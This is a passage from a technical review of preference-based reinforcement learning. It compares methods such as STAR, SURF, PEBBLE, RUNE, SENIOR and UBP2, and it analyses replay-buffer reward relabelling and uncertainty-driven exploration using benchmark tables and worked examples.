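| Method | Locomotion | Meta-world | Average |
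|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |

STAR's average is 34.8% higher than Meta-Reward-Net's. An ablation on three of the tasks measures what each part of STAR contributes. Scores are returns for Cheetah and success rates in percent for the other tasks.

| Version | Cheetah | Window Open | Sweep Into |
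|---|---|---|---|
| Full STAR | 713.5 | 65.0 | 81.2 |
| Without label smoothing | 609.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 |
| Without the conservative critic | 579.7 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0 | 41.6 |

Both parts help on every task, and removing the conservative critic hurts performance more than removing the smoothing. STAR's equations build on TD3, another off-policy algorithm, while PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, so a comparison between STAR and PEBBLE might partly reflect the difference between those two algorithms. The ablation avoids this problem because it compares versions of STAR with each other.

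The two tables are hard to reconcile. A Meta-world score of 1.000 means that STAR on average matched soft actor-critic trained with the true reward, yet STAR opened the window in only 65% of attempts. If soft actor-critic succeeded every time on that task, STAR's normalised score there was 0.65, and its scores on the other two tasks would have to average 1.175, well above soft actor-critic's. Soft actor-critic may have done unusually badly on Window Open, or the ablation may come from separate runs or an earlier point in training. Bai and colleagues do not list soft actor-critic's scores, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Counting Window Open as 0.65 and the other two tasks as 1 would lower STAR's overall average to 0.88, which is still the highest of the four.

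On Cheetah, Bai and colleagues also measured how much the critic overestimated returns. They compared its average estimate over 10,000 states with the return that the current policy earned under the true reward. The overestimate was 7% for STAR, 25% for Meta-Reward-Net and 32% for SURF. They attribute STAR's lower figure to the policy penalty.

This comparison depends on the scale of the learned reward, which preference labels do not determine. If the reward model gives 1.0 for every step of good running and the true reward is 0.8, a critic that predicts the learned return perfectly will appear to overestimate by 25%. Label smoothing limits how far apart the learned rewards are, so it could lower the measured overestimate without any change in the critic. Bai and colleagues do not mention any rescaling, and they report the overestimate for a single task. The measurements of critic error in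 Meta-Reward-Net have the same weakness.

STAR also works with fixed datasets, where the agent cannot gather new experience. Bai and colleagues tested this using human labels from an earlier study. They report a gain of 29.7% over the state of the art on D4RL, a standard collection of such datasets, but their own results show a much smaller lead over DTR, the strongest competing method. STAR averaged 58.7 in mazes and 91.5 in locomotion, compared with 55.9 and 88.7 for DTR, a gain of about 4% overall. On a separate set of robot-arm tasks, STAR averaged 77.0, below Inverse Preference Learning's 79.3.

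### Why the results for SURF disagree

SURF beat PEBBLE in every comparison by Park and colleagues but did worse than PEBBLE on both groups of tasks in STAR's experiments. In Meta-Reward-Net's experiments, the two were almost equal on locomotion. The results differ most on Walker with 100 labels, where Park and colleagues found a large gain from SURF over five runs. Liu and colleagues found almost none over ten runs, although they used SURF's published code and settings.

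A smaller budget could explain part of the difference on Window Open, where Park and colleagues used 400 labels and Bai and colleagues used 100. A reward model trained on fewer labels makes more mistakes, and pseudo-labels can then reinforce those mistakes. But this explanation does not fit Walker, where the SURF paper reported its largest gains at 50 and 100 labels.

The timing of the feedback may matter too, though no experiment has tested this. Park and colleagues held a feedback session every 20,000 steps on Walker and Cheetah, while STAR's settings list 5,000 steps for all tasks. At STAR's interval, ten sessions would span 45,000 steps instead of 180,000. SURF collects its unlabelled pairs at the same sessions, so nearly all its pseudo-labels would then concern early, clumsy behaviour.

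Each group also had more reason to tune its own method than its rivals', and Bai took part in both studies in which SURF did poorly. SURF's sixfold saving on Window Open may therefore not hold for other tasks or settings. STAR's lead may not hold more widely either, because the evidence for it so far comes from its own developers' comparisons.

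## Relabelling past experience when the reward model changes

Each feedback session should make the reward model more accurate, but it also leaves the rewards in the replay buffer out of date. Those rewards come from earlier versions of the model, which may have assigned quite different values to the same behaviour.

Without relabelling, most rewards in the buffer would soon be out of date. With 1,400 labels on Walker, PEBBLE explores for 10,000 steps and then holds ten feedback sessions, 20,000 steps apart. By 20,000 steps after the last session, the buffer contains 210,000 transitions. If PEBBLE never updated the stored rewards, 10,000 of these would have the intrinsic reward from exploration, 180,000 would have rewards from nine earlier versions of the reward model, and only 20,000, or 9.5%, would have rewards from the current version. The critic would learn from random samples of this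 mixture, which Lee and colleagues say can make learning unstable.

### How old rewards distort the critic

A small example shows the size of the problem. Suppose one action leaves the robot in the same state, and the policy always takes that action there. The first reward model gave the action +0.8, perhaps because the early labels favoured anything that kept the robot off the floor. The model trained after the next feedback session gives it −0.5. Half of the buffer's transitions for this action have the old reward and half have the new one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example ignores soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions.

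The critic's target is the stored reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which here is the same state again. Since the critic trains on both kinds of transition equally often, its estimate settles where it equals the average target:

$$Q = \frac{0.8 + (-0.5)}{2} + 0.99\,Q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = \frac{0.15}{1 - 0.99} = 15.$$

Under the new model alone, the value would be $-0.5/0.01 = -50$, and under the old model alone it would be 80. The estimate of 15 matches neither, and its sign is wrong under the new model, so the agent would still prefer the action that the new model penalises over an alternative worth 0.

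New experience dilutes the old rewards slowly. If a share $p$ of the transitions has the old reward, the value estimate settles at $130p - 50$. The estimate drops below zero only when the buffer holds more than 1.6 new transitions for each old one, and it reaches −45 only at 25 to one. To collect those new transitions, the agent has to keep repeating the behaviour the teacher rejected.

Old rewards can do harm even when the reward model has learned nothing new. Labels don't determine the reward's zero point, so two versions of the model can differ by a constant and still predict the same preferences. Suppose the new version gives every state and action 0.3 less than the old one. If all episodes are equally long, either version on its own ranks policies in the same order. But in a buffer that mixes the two, rewards are 0.3 higher per step for old transitions than for new ones, which can raise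 value estimates by as much as 30. The critic would then overrate the agent's earlier behaviour, even though nothing in the teacher's feedback supports this.

The same problem occurs outside preference learning. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies several agents that learn to cooperate, with an extra reward whose weights can change after every episode. The replay buffer holds 5,000 episodes, so a single training batch can mix rewards from thousands of different weightings. The paper calls this "replay-buffer contamination". The extra reward was only about 5% as large as the main one, so the paper attributes the agents' failure to the constant changes rather than to the size of the reward. The paper lists as an open problem how to derive a general bound on the error in the critic's targets, given how far the weights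 have drifted and how old the data are.

### Discarding, keeping or recomputing the rewards

The simplest way to avoid stale rewards is to discard old experience, as the on-policy algorithms in the 2017 method do. Another option is to keep old experience but sample it less often. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) does this for environments whose dynamics change, for example when the same motor command starts to move a robot differently. The method measures how much the change affects each kind of transition and sets sampling priorities accordingly. On four simulated benchmarks, it improved the performance of off-policy algorithms by 11.54% over the best competing replay methods. Sampling old data less often makes sense there because the recorded next state may be out of date, and correcting it requires going back to the environment.

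In preference-based learning only the reward goes out of date, and a program can recompute it exactly as the current model would have given it. PEBBLE does so for the whole buffer after every feedback session:

1. Train the three reward networks on all labels collected so far.
2. Read the stored states and actions from the buffer, a large batch at a time.
3. Compute the reward of each transition as the average output of the three networks.
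4. Write this number over the stored reward, and leave the state, action and next state as they are.
5. Resume training, and use the same reward model for every new transition until the next session.

In the example, all the stored copies now have a reward of −0.5, and the critic's estimate moves towards −50.

Many later methods have kept this step. According to *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), *SURF* and *Meta-Reward-Net* both relabel the whole buffer. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) relabels both of its buffers, one of which is for temporary storage. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same step to a different learning algorithm, deep Q-learning, with a language model as the teacher.

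The remaining option is to compute rewards only when the agent draws a batch, as Ibarz and colleagues did in 2018. The open-source library imitation supports this with a reward wrapper around the replay buffer. If the reward model changes only at feedback sessions, this method gives the critic the same rewards as rewriting the buffer, and the two differ only in the computing resources they use.

### What relabelling costs

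PEBBLE averages the outputs of three reward networks, so relabelling a buffer of one million transitions takes three million network evaluations. The buffer is much smaller for most of a run. On Walker, it contains 10,000 transitions at the first session and 190,000 at the tenth. The ten rounds of relabelling cover one million transitions in total, so together they also take three million evaluations.

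Calculating rewards at each draw takes more compute because the agent draws the same transition many times. With 1,024 transitions in a batch and one update per step, the 180,000 steps between the first session and the tenth require 553 million evaluations, 184 times as many.

| Treatment of old experience | Rewards in a training batch | Experience the agent can use | Evaluations for old experience, Walker |
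|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | current | only the most recent | none |
| Keep the stored rewards | a mixture of old and current | all | none |
| Rewrite the whole buffer | current | all | 3 million |
| Compute rewards at each draw | current | all | 553 million |

More generally, let $N$ be the number of transitions in the buffer, $B$ the number in a batch and $K$ the number of updates before the reward model changes again. Rewriting the buffer is cheaper when

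$$N < B \times K.$$

With $B = 1{,}024$ and $K = 20{,}000$, the right-hand side is about 20 million, so rewriting the stored rewards takes far less computation. *Meta-Reward-Net* also adjusts its reward model between feedback sessions, on some tasks every 1,000 steps. At that interval, the two options take about the same amount of computation for a buffer of one million transitions. If a method changed its reward model after every update, computing rewards at each draw would be the only practical choice.

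Relabelling adds little computation when the reward networks are small, although *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, calls the heavy computation it requires the main limitation of PEBBLE's approach. In the 20,000 updates between two Walker feedback sessions, the critic trains on about 20 million sampled transitions. Relabelling the buffer at the tenth session adds 570,000 evaluations of small networks, less than 3% of that number, and an evaluation takes less computation than a training update. The review also describes PEBBLE as relabelling stored preferences, but PEBBLE relabels rewards and leaves the teacher's answers unchanged.

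The criticism is stronger when the reward model is large. Suppose a model that takes images as input needs 10 milliseconds for each transition. Relabelling a million transitions one after another would take 2.8 hours after every session, or more than four days over 39 sessions. Computing rewards each time transitions are drawn would not help, since 20,000 updates would take 57 hours. Such a system would need to process many transitions in parallel, hold fewer sessions or keep a smaller buffer.

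### Using old experience without new labels or steps

Relabelling takes only computing time, with no new labels from the teacher or steps in the environment. The teacher's earlier answers have already trained the reward model, and the buffer already records what the agent did and what happened next.

One session can therefore affect far more experience than the teacher has seen. On Walker, the 140 comparisons in a session cover at most 14,000 steps, yet relabelling after the tenth session can change the rewards of 190,000 transitions. Relabelling applies the information in the existing labels to everything the agent has done, so the agent can learn from past attempts that it could not evaluate properly at the time, but it adds no information about what the teacher wants. Any saving in labels comes indirectly, from an agent that improves in fewer steps and so can show the teacher more competent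 behaviour before the feedback budget runs out.

Without relabelling, the intrinsic rewards from the exploration phase would be especially misleading, because they measure novelty rather than progress on the task. A robot that throws itself onto its back for the first time may receive a higher reward than one that stands up for the tenth time. If these rewards stayed in the buffer, the critic would keep learning to value unusual postures after the teacher had started to ask for walking. Once PEBBLE has relabelled both transitions, the critic can learn from them how the robot ends up on its back and how it gets to its feet.

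The method doesn't depend on how the early experience was collected. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, the agent first trains on an arbitrary substitute reward to fill a small buffer. The language model then compares segments from this buffer, and the first reward model learns from its answers. The substitute reward needn't encourage good traffic control, as long as it produces traffic situations worth comparing, because relabelling later replaces it in the data.

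*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* tests what happens when old data keep their first rewards. Its method starts with low-quality transitions, all given a reward of zero, and normally replaces the zeros later with the learned reward. In a test on Walker, with numerical ratings as feedback instead of comparisons, the zeros stayed for the whole run and performance suffered. A reward of zero can be too high. For example, if the learned reward for lying on the floor is −0.5 per step, keeping the zero raises the value of staying there from −50 to 0. The experiment covers only the added low-quality data, so it does not show how much harm the agent's own outdated rewards cause.

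### PEBBLE's ablation on Quadruped

In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of relabelling more directly. They trained the four-legged Quadruped robot to walk with 1,400 queries to a scripted teacher, and ran each version of the algorithm ten times. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and adding unsupervised pre-training improved it further. They think relabelling makes the agent robust to changes in its reward model. They published learning curves for this experiment rather than a table of final scores, so the evidence is better for the ranking of the versions than for the size of each gain.

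Relabelling has many chances to help on Quadruped, where PEBBLE holds 20 feedback sessions instead of ten. Without relabelling, 20,000 steps after the last session, only 4.9% of the buffer would have rewards from the final model. Because the reward model no longer changes, that share would then grow, reaching 61% by step one million if the agent kept all its experience. Stale rewards should therefore do the most damage while the teacher is still answering queries, which is also when the agent's behaviour determines what the teacher sees.

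The ablation covers one task, and its only comparison is between relabelling and keeping the old rewards. A soft actor-critic agent that emptied its buffer after every feedback session would also train only on current rewards. Comparing it with PEBBLE would show how much of the gain comes from reusing experience and how much from avoiding contradictory rewards.

Newer papers have mostly adopted the step without measuring it again. Recent changes concern what relabelling leaves untouched, above all the critic.

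### The critic still reflects the old reward

Relabelling changes the buffer immediately, but the critic has to learn the new values through further training. In the earlier example, suppose that every stored copy had the old reward, so the critic's estimate was 80 when the new model arrived. Relabelling sets all the rewards to −0.5. If each update replaced the estimate with its target exactly, the estimate after $n$ updates would be

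$$Q_n = -50 + 130 \times 0.99^n.$$

The first update lowers it only from 80 to 78.7, because the target still contains the old estimate of the next state's value. It falls below zero after 96 updates and below −45 after 325.

Soft actor-critic is slower still, because its targets use a copy of the critic that often moves only 0.5% of the way towards the critic after each update. Even if the critic always matched its target, the copy's distance from −50 would shrink by only 0.005% per update, and the estimate would need about 19,000 updates to fall below zero. On Walker, with one update per step, the next feedback session would come soon afterwards and change the reward again.

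This is close to a worst case, because the robot never leaves the state. Choices between actions can adapt much sooner when the actions' immediate rewards differ, since those rewards enter the targets directly. But a slow critic still limits how often it makes sense to change the reward. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes the same argument about its agents, noting that even without the buffer, weights that change after every episode can change the reward faster than the value function can adapt.

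An agent can run extra updates on the relabelled buffer before it takes its next step, which takes computing time but no new experience. The agent can also reset the critic. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes PoLiCER, which selectively resets a reward network together with its Q-function. It uses the critic's outputs to choose when to reset and which networks. The resets are mainly meant to address the reward model's overfitting to early feedback, which leads the critic to overestimate values. This risk grows when queries come only from behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce, as they do in PoLiCER.

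A reset removes the old estimates at once, but it also removes what the networks had learned correctly. Relabelling helps the networks recover without waiting for fresh data, because a new reward network can train on all the stored labels and a new Q-function can train on the whole buffer with consistent rewards. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperforms existing preference-based methods on locomotion and manipulation tasks. This result measures the combined effect of the resets and the new query rule.

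### Missing behaviour and wrong rewards

Accurate rewards can't make up for experience missing from the buffer. If a robot has only rolled, crawled and stood, relabelling can show the critic which of these the teacher prefers, but no stored transition shows what happens when the robot runs, so the agent still has to discover running by itself. A random batch may also consist mostly of early falls, leaving little room for more relevant experience. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing half of each batch from recent trajectories.

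Relabelling can also spread a reward model's mistakes. If the model wrongly rewards a robot for putting its left leg forward, as in the earlier example, relabelling applies that mistake to the entire buffer and may overwrite rewards that were more accurate. Without relabelling, the mistake would affect only the transitions the agent collects while it uses that model.

Relabelling also makes a mistake in the reward model easier to undo. If the next feedback session corrects the model, PEBBLE overwrites every wrong reward, whereas an agent that keeps its stored rewards would go on learning from the wrong ones until they left the buffer. An early mistake is therefore less serious than one in the final session, after which no new labels arrive and the rewards no longer change.

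*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in statistical terms. Its agent learns skills without a task reward, and each stored trajectory is labelled with the skill that produced it. These labels are noisy because trajectories with the same start and end can have different labels. The method replaces them with labels computed from the agent's current representation of states. This removes the random variation and can make training more stable, but the new labels depend on the representation they help to train, so errors in it can bias them. Relabelling a reward buffer likewise makes the rewards consistent but dependent on a single model.

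Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the reward model's reliability depends on how much behaviour the labelled clips cover, and that they cover too little. Relabelling applies the model to everything in the buffer, including behaviour far from any labelled clip.

A good final policy does not prove that the reward model is good either. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. This can miss rewards that fail to train a new policy from scratch and so do not capture the intended behaviour. PEBBLE's policy learns from a whole sequence of reward models, and some of its skills may come from earlier versions. The final version might reward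 that policy's behaviour correctly but mislabel much of the older experience in the buffer. One way to check would be to train a new agent on the final reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did.

### Hindsight experience replay changes the goal

"Relabelling" is also the usual name for a technique with a different purpose. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that can pursue many goals and learn only whether they have reached the current one. An untrained agent almost never reaches its goal, so nearly every step earns the same reward and the agent has little to learn from. The method reuses a failed attempt by treating the state where the agent ended up as if it had been the goal.

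"Hindsight Experience Replay" includes a test with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target pattern. Suppose the agent starts at 0000 with the target 1111 and ends at 0110. The method stores the episode with its original target, then stores it again with 0110 as the target and recomputes the rewards. The second copy contains a success, so the agent can learn from it how to reach 0110.

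With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, and random flipping will practically never find the target. A deep Q-learning agent solved the task for up to 50 bits with hindsight replay, but only up to 13 without it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a distant target, and pick up and place an object. DDPG, another off-policy algorithm, could not solve any of these tasks without hindsight replay.

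Hindsight replay resembles PEBBLE's relabelling in that it keeps the recorded states and actions and computes new rewards for them. Both methods work because neither the goal nor the reward affects how the environment responds to an action. But in hindsight replay, the reward function $r(s, a, g)$ is known and fixed, and relabelling changes only the goal $g$.

In hindsight replay, the critic also takes the goal as an input, so it can learn from both copies of an episode without contradiction. It learns separate values for the same action with the targets 1111 and 0110, so the relabelled copy serves as an additional training example. PEBBLE's critic has no input that identifies which reward model produced a reward. Two different rewards for the same state and action would therefore contradict each other, so PEBBLE corrects its existing examples by replacing the old reward with the new one.

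Hindsight replay can also change the goal when it samples a transition. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes this variant, which replaces the goal of each sampled transition with some probability and then recomputes the reward. *GCHR* (2025), which builds on the technique, can use any state the agent reached later in the same episode as the new goal.

*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) extends the idea from goals to reward functions in general. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that a behaviour is good at earning, to relabel each stored transition with whichever of the agent's tasks it fits best. In PEBBLE the task stays the same throughout, and the rewards change because the teacher's answers have improved the estimate of the task's reward function.

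*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies hindsight relabelling to "preference vectors", which are unrelated to comparisons of clips despite the confusing name. A preference vector contains the weights of several objectives, such as speed and energy use. The paper stresses that swapping one goal for another does not change how the reward function is defined, and studies what happens when an algorithm swaps preference vectors in the same way.

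### Assigning rewards to a fixed dataset

Offline learning involves a step even more like PEBBLE's relabelling. The agent has a fixed dataset, often without rewards, and cannot collect more experience. A common approach is to train a reward model on comparisons of recorded clips, use it to label every transition with a reward, and then run an ordinary offline algorithm on the labelled data.

Relabelling a fixed dataset uses the same computation as in PEBBLE, but its role is different. In the simplest version, it happens once, after the teacher has answered all the queries. There are no earlier learned rewards to replace, and the critic trains only on the final reward, so it has no outdated estimates to correct. Methods that choose their queries in several rounds, which Yang and colleagues study for fixed datasets, do change the reward model along the way. Even then, the agent could postpone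 its main training until after the last answer, because training earlier would not add data to the dataset.

PEBBLE can't wait in this way, because the agent has to improve before it can produce better clips for the teacher. However, if the reward model overrates a behaviour, the teacher may see new clips of it and reject them while queries remain. An offline agent that exploits the same error produces no new clips, so the teacher can catch the error only if the original dataset contains that behaviour.

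## Exploring where the learned reward is uncertain

The teacher can judge only behaviour that the agent has already produced. If a robot arm has never touched a door handle, no clip shows it doing so, and neither a better query rule nor relabelling can create that clip. PEBBLE explicitly encourages exploration only before the first query. After that it relies on soft actor-critic's random actions, which mostly produce variations on what the agent already does.

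Several later methods add an exploration bonus to the learned reward while the teacher is still answering queries. By then a reward model exists, so the bonus can depend on where the labels still leave the reward uncertain.

### RUNE: a bonus for disagreement

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an exploration bonus from the three reward networks that PEBBLE already trains. Each network trains on different random batches of the same labels. To fit those labels, the networks must make similar predictions about the labelled clips, but their predictions can differ on other behaviour.

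The method, called RUNE, uses the average of the networks' outputs as the reward, as PEBBLE does, and adds a bonus proportional to their standard deviation:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat{r}_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t \, \hat{r}_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t.$$

Suppose all three networks predict a reward of 0.6 for one action, but predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for another. Both actions have a mean of 0.6, but the second has a standard deviation of 0.245. With $\beta_0 = 0.05$, the value used in the experiments, the second action gets a bonus of 0.012, so the agent slightly prefers it. The networks' outputs lie between −1 and 1, which keeps the bonus below about 0.05 per step. The bonus therefore matters mainly when actions have similar predicted rewards, although it can add up over a run of uncertain states.

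RUNE changes the PEBBLE loop in only a few places:

1. After each feedback session, the three networks train on all the labels.
2. RUNE recomputes the mean and the standard deviation for every transition in the replay buffer and stores both.
3. When soft actor-critic draws a batch, RUNE combines the two numbers using the current $\beta_t$.
4. The agent learns from the combined reward and collects new transitions, from which the next queries come.

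The bonus needs relabelling for the same reason as the reward. Otherwise, the critic would keep learning high values for states where the learned reward was uncertain ten sessions ago, even if the teacher had since judged many clips of them.

The bonus shrinks because new labels bring the networks' predictions closer together and because $\beta_t$ falls with every step. Liang and colleagues tried decay rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which halve $\beta_t$ about every 690, 6,900 and 69,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, the fastest decay leaves less than 0.01% of the original weight and the slowest leaves 90%.

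Liang and colleagues expect the standard deviation of the networks' rewards to approach zero as labels accumulate. Comparisons can't guarantee this, because they don't fix the zero point of each network's rewards. But a constant gap between the networks does little harm, because it adds the same bonus to every state and action.

A more practical weakness is that the decay schedule depends on the number of steps, not the number of labels left. If the feedback budget runs out while $\beta_t$ is still large, the agent keeps seeking out states that the teacher will never judge.

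### How much RUNE helped

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-world manipulation tasks with an error-free scripted teacher. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of success rates at the end of training, over five runs.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
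| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

The spreads are very large. Five runs have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40 if four always succeed and one always fails. The gain on Sweep Into with 10,000 queries may therefore be due to a single run. If the two methods were equally good and exactly one of the ten runs failed, that run would be PEBBLE's half the time.

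Tuning may also have favoured RUNE. Liang and colleagues tuned its exploration settings and reported the best results, while PEBBLE kept its original settings. Even if the bonus had no effect and each run succeeded with a probability of 0.8, testing three decay rates with five independent runs each would produce at least one rate where all five runs succeeded about 70% of the time.

The results are more convincing together than individually. Across seven tasks with two label budgets each, RUNE improved the mean success rate in twelve cases and tied in the two where PEBBLE already succeeded every time. Button Press used the on-policy Preference PPO instead of PEBBLE, and RUNE raised its success rate from 0.46 to 0.64 with 20,000 queries. On all seven tasks, RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as the original method with the full number.

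Some of this gain comes from added exploration of any kind. Liang and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with three bonuses that don't use the teacher's feedback. These were based on state entropy, errors in predicting the next state, and disagreement among five models that predict the next state. Each sped up learning, but less than RUNE did. On Door Open, the reward model trained with RUNE was also closer to the true reward, by a measure designed to compare reward functions independently of any one policy. They measured this on states reached by a random policy, which would rarely open the door, so the result is weaker evidence about the reward model's accuracy near success.

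### SENIOR: a bonus for places the teacher has liked

Disagreement shows where the reward model is unsure, whether or not the behaviour there could be any good. The exploration part of *SENIOR* instead favours positions that are common in clips people prefer but rare in the agent's own experience. It uses the same kind of density estimate as the query rule, a smoothed count of how many recorded hand positions lie nearby. If $\hat{f}_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the density in the preference data and $\hat{f}_{\mathcal{E}}$ the density in a sample of the agent's experience, the score of a position $p$ is

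$$g(p) = \frac{\hat{f}_{\mathcal{P}}(p)}{\hat{f}_{\mathcal{E}}(p)}.$$

Suppose the density near a door handle is 2 in the preference data and 0.5 in the agent's experience, so the score is 4. A spot in mid-air with densities of 0.1 and 1 scores 0.1. The method rescales the scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0, multiplies them by a weight that decays as in RUNE, and adds them to the learned reward. As the agent spends more time near the handle, $\hat{f}_{\mathcal{E}}$ rises there and the bonus falls.

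The rescored transitions go into a separate buffer, which supplies part of each training batch. The rescaling makes the bonus sensitive to outliers. If a third position scored 40, the handle's bonus would drop from 1 to 0.10 even though nothing about the handle had changed.

The equations also do not specify how the losing clip in each pair affects $\hat{f}_{\mathcal{P}}$. If positions from both clips count equally, the density measures what the teacher has seen and only indirectly what the teacher prefers.

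*SENIOR* can run on top of PEBBLE or Meta-Reward-Net. The table gives success rates in percent after a million steps, averaged over five runs with a scripted teacher. These rates reflect the combined effect of the exploration bonus and the query rule.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net with RUNE | PEBBLE with SENIOR | Meta-Reward-Net with SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 250 | 82 | 54 | 76 | 92 | 98 |
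| Window Close | 250 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 98 | 100 |
| Handle Press | 250 | 42 | 58 | 76 | 94 | 100 |
| Window Open | 250 | 20 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 90 |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 42 | 80 | 100 |
| Door Unlock | 1,000 | 52 | 48 | 66 | 84 | 96 |
| Average | | 53 | 60 | 70 | 86 | 97 |

In a further test on Door Lock with different label budgets, Meta-Reward-Net with SENIOR came close to 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. The table also provides an outside test of RUNE, which improved on PEBBLE in three tasks, tied in one and did worse in two, most clearly on Door Lock. The budgets were smaller than in RUNE's own experiments, so the networks had fewer labels to learn where they should agree.

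*SENIOR* then tested policies on a real UR5 robot arm, which located objects with a depth camera and printed markers. It first adapted the simulated tasks to match the real set-up and retrained every method on them. It then tried the best policy from all of each method's runs 20 times on the arm. Success rates are in percent.

| Real task | PEBBLE | Meta-Reward-Net | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net with RUNE | QPA | Meta-Reward-Net with SENIOR |
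|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 50 | 55 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 85 |
| Door Close | 45 | 80 | 65 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Box Open | 30 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Box Close | 10 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 60 |

The arm did not explore or learn during these trials, so they test how well a finished policy works on real hardware, not feedback efficiency. On Door Open, QPA and both versions of RUNE succeeded every time in simulation but at most 40% of the time on the arm. The performance of SENIOR's policies dropped less, but the trials used only the best run of each method, so they don't show how often training failed.

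### UBP2: planning towards uncertainty

RUNE's agent has to learn through experience that an uncertain state is worth visiting. An agent with a model of the environment can look for such states in advance. *UBP2* trains three ensembles: one predicts rewards, one predicts the next state, and one estimates the value of a state and action. At each real step, a planner imagines short sequences of actions and looks for the one with the highest expected

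$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left[ \mu^r + \lambda_r \sigma^r + \lambda_d \sigma^d \right] + \gamma^H \left[ \mu^q + \lambda_q \sigma^q \right].$$

Here $\mu$ is an ensemble's average prediction and $\sigma$ its uncertainty, for the reward ($r$), the dynamics ($d$) and the value ($q$). The horizon $H$ is 7 or 11 steps, and the value at the end stands in for everything later. The weights $\lambda$ adjust themselves during training. The algorithm runs as follows:

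1. The planner draws 512 sequences of actions, scores them in the learned model and keeps the best 64.
2. It draws new sequences similar to those 64, and goes through six such rounds in all.
3. The agent carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again from the new state.
4. The ensembles and an ordinary policy network train on the stored experience.
5. Every 2,500 steps the teacher answers 12 to 50 queries about 10-step segments.
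6. When the budget is used up, the agent stops planning and follows the policy network.

The last step avoids RUNE's problem with the decay schedule, because the agent stops seeking uncertainty when the labels end. On the task with the fewest labels, 500 in total and 12 per session, they run out after about 105,000 steps of a million-step run. Until then, planning takes a lot of computation. With a horizon of 7, each real step requires 3,072 imagined sequences, or about 21,500 imagined steps.

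*UBP2* also changes how it chooses queries. Each reward network predicts the probability that the first segment in a candidate pair wins, and the pair's score is the mean of these predictions plus their standard deviation. The paper describes this as a preference for promising and uncertain segments, but the formula in its pseudocode can favour pairs with an obvious winner. For example, predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 score 0.83, while three predictions of 0.99 score 0.99. The score also depends on the order of the segments, so swapping them in the pair with the obvious winner would lower its score from 0.99 to 0.01.

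The agent trained from scratch on ten Meta-world tasks, with a scripted teacher. The baselines were RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and a version of *UBP2* that planned without uncertainty bonuses or the new query rule. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the whole run after discarding the best and worst quarters of the results. Because the average covers the whole run, an agent that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same final level late.

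| Task | Labels | UBP2 | Planning without bonuses | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| Window Close | 500 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Handle Press | 1,000 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Coffee Button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Faucet Open | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
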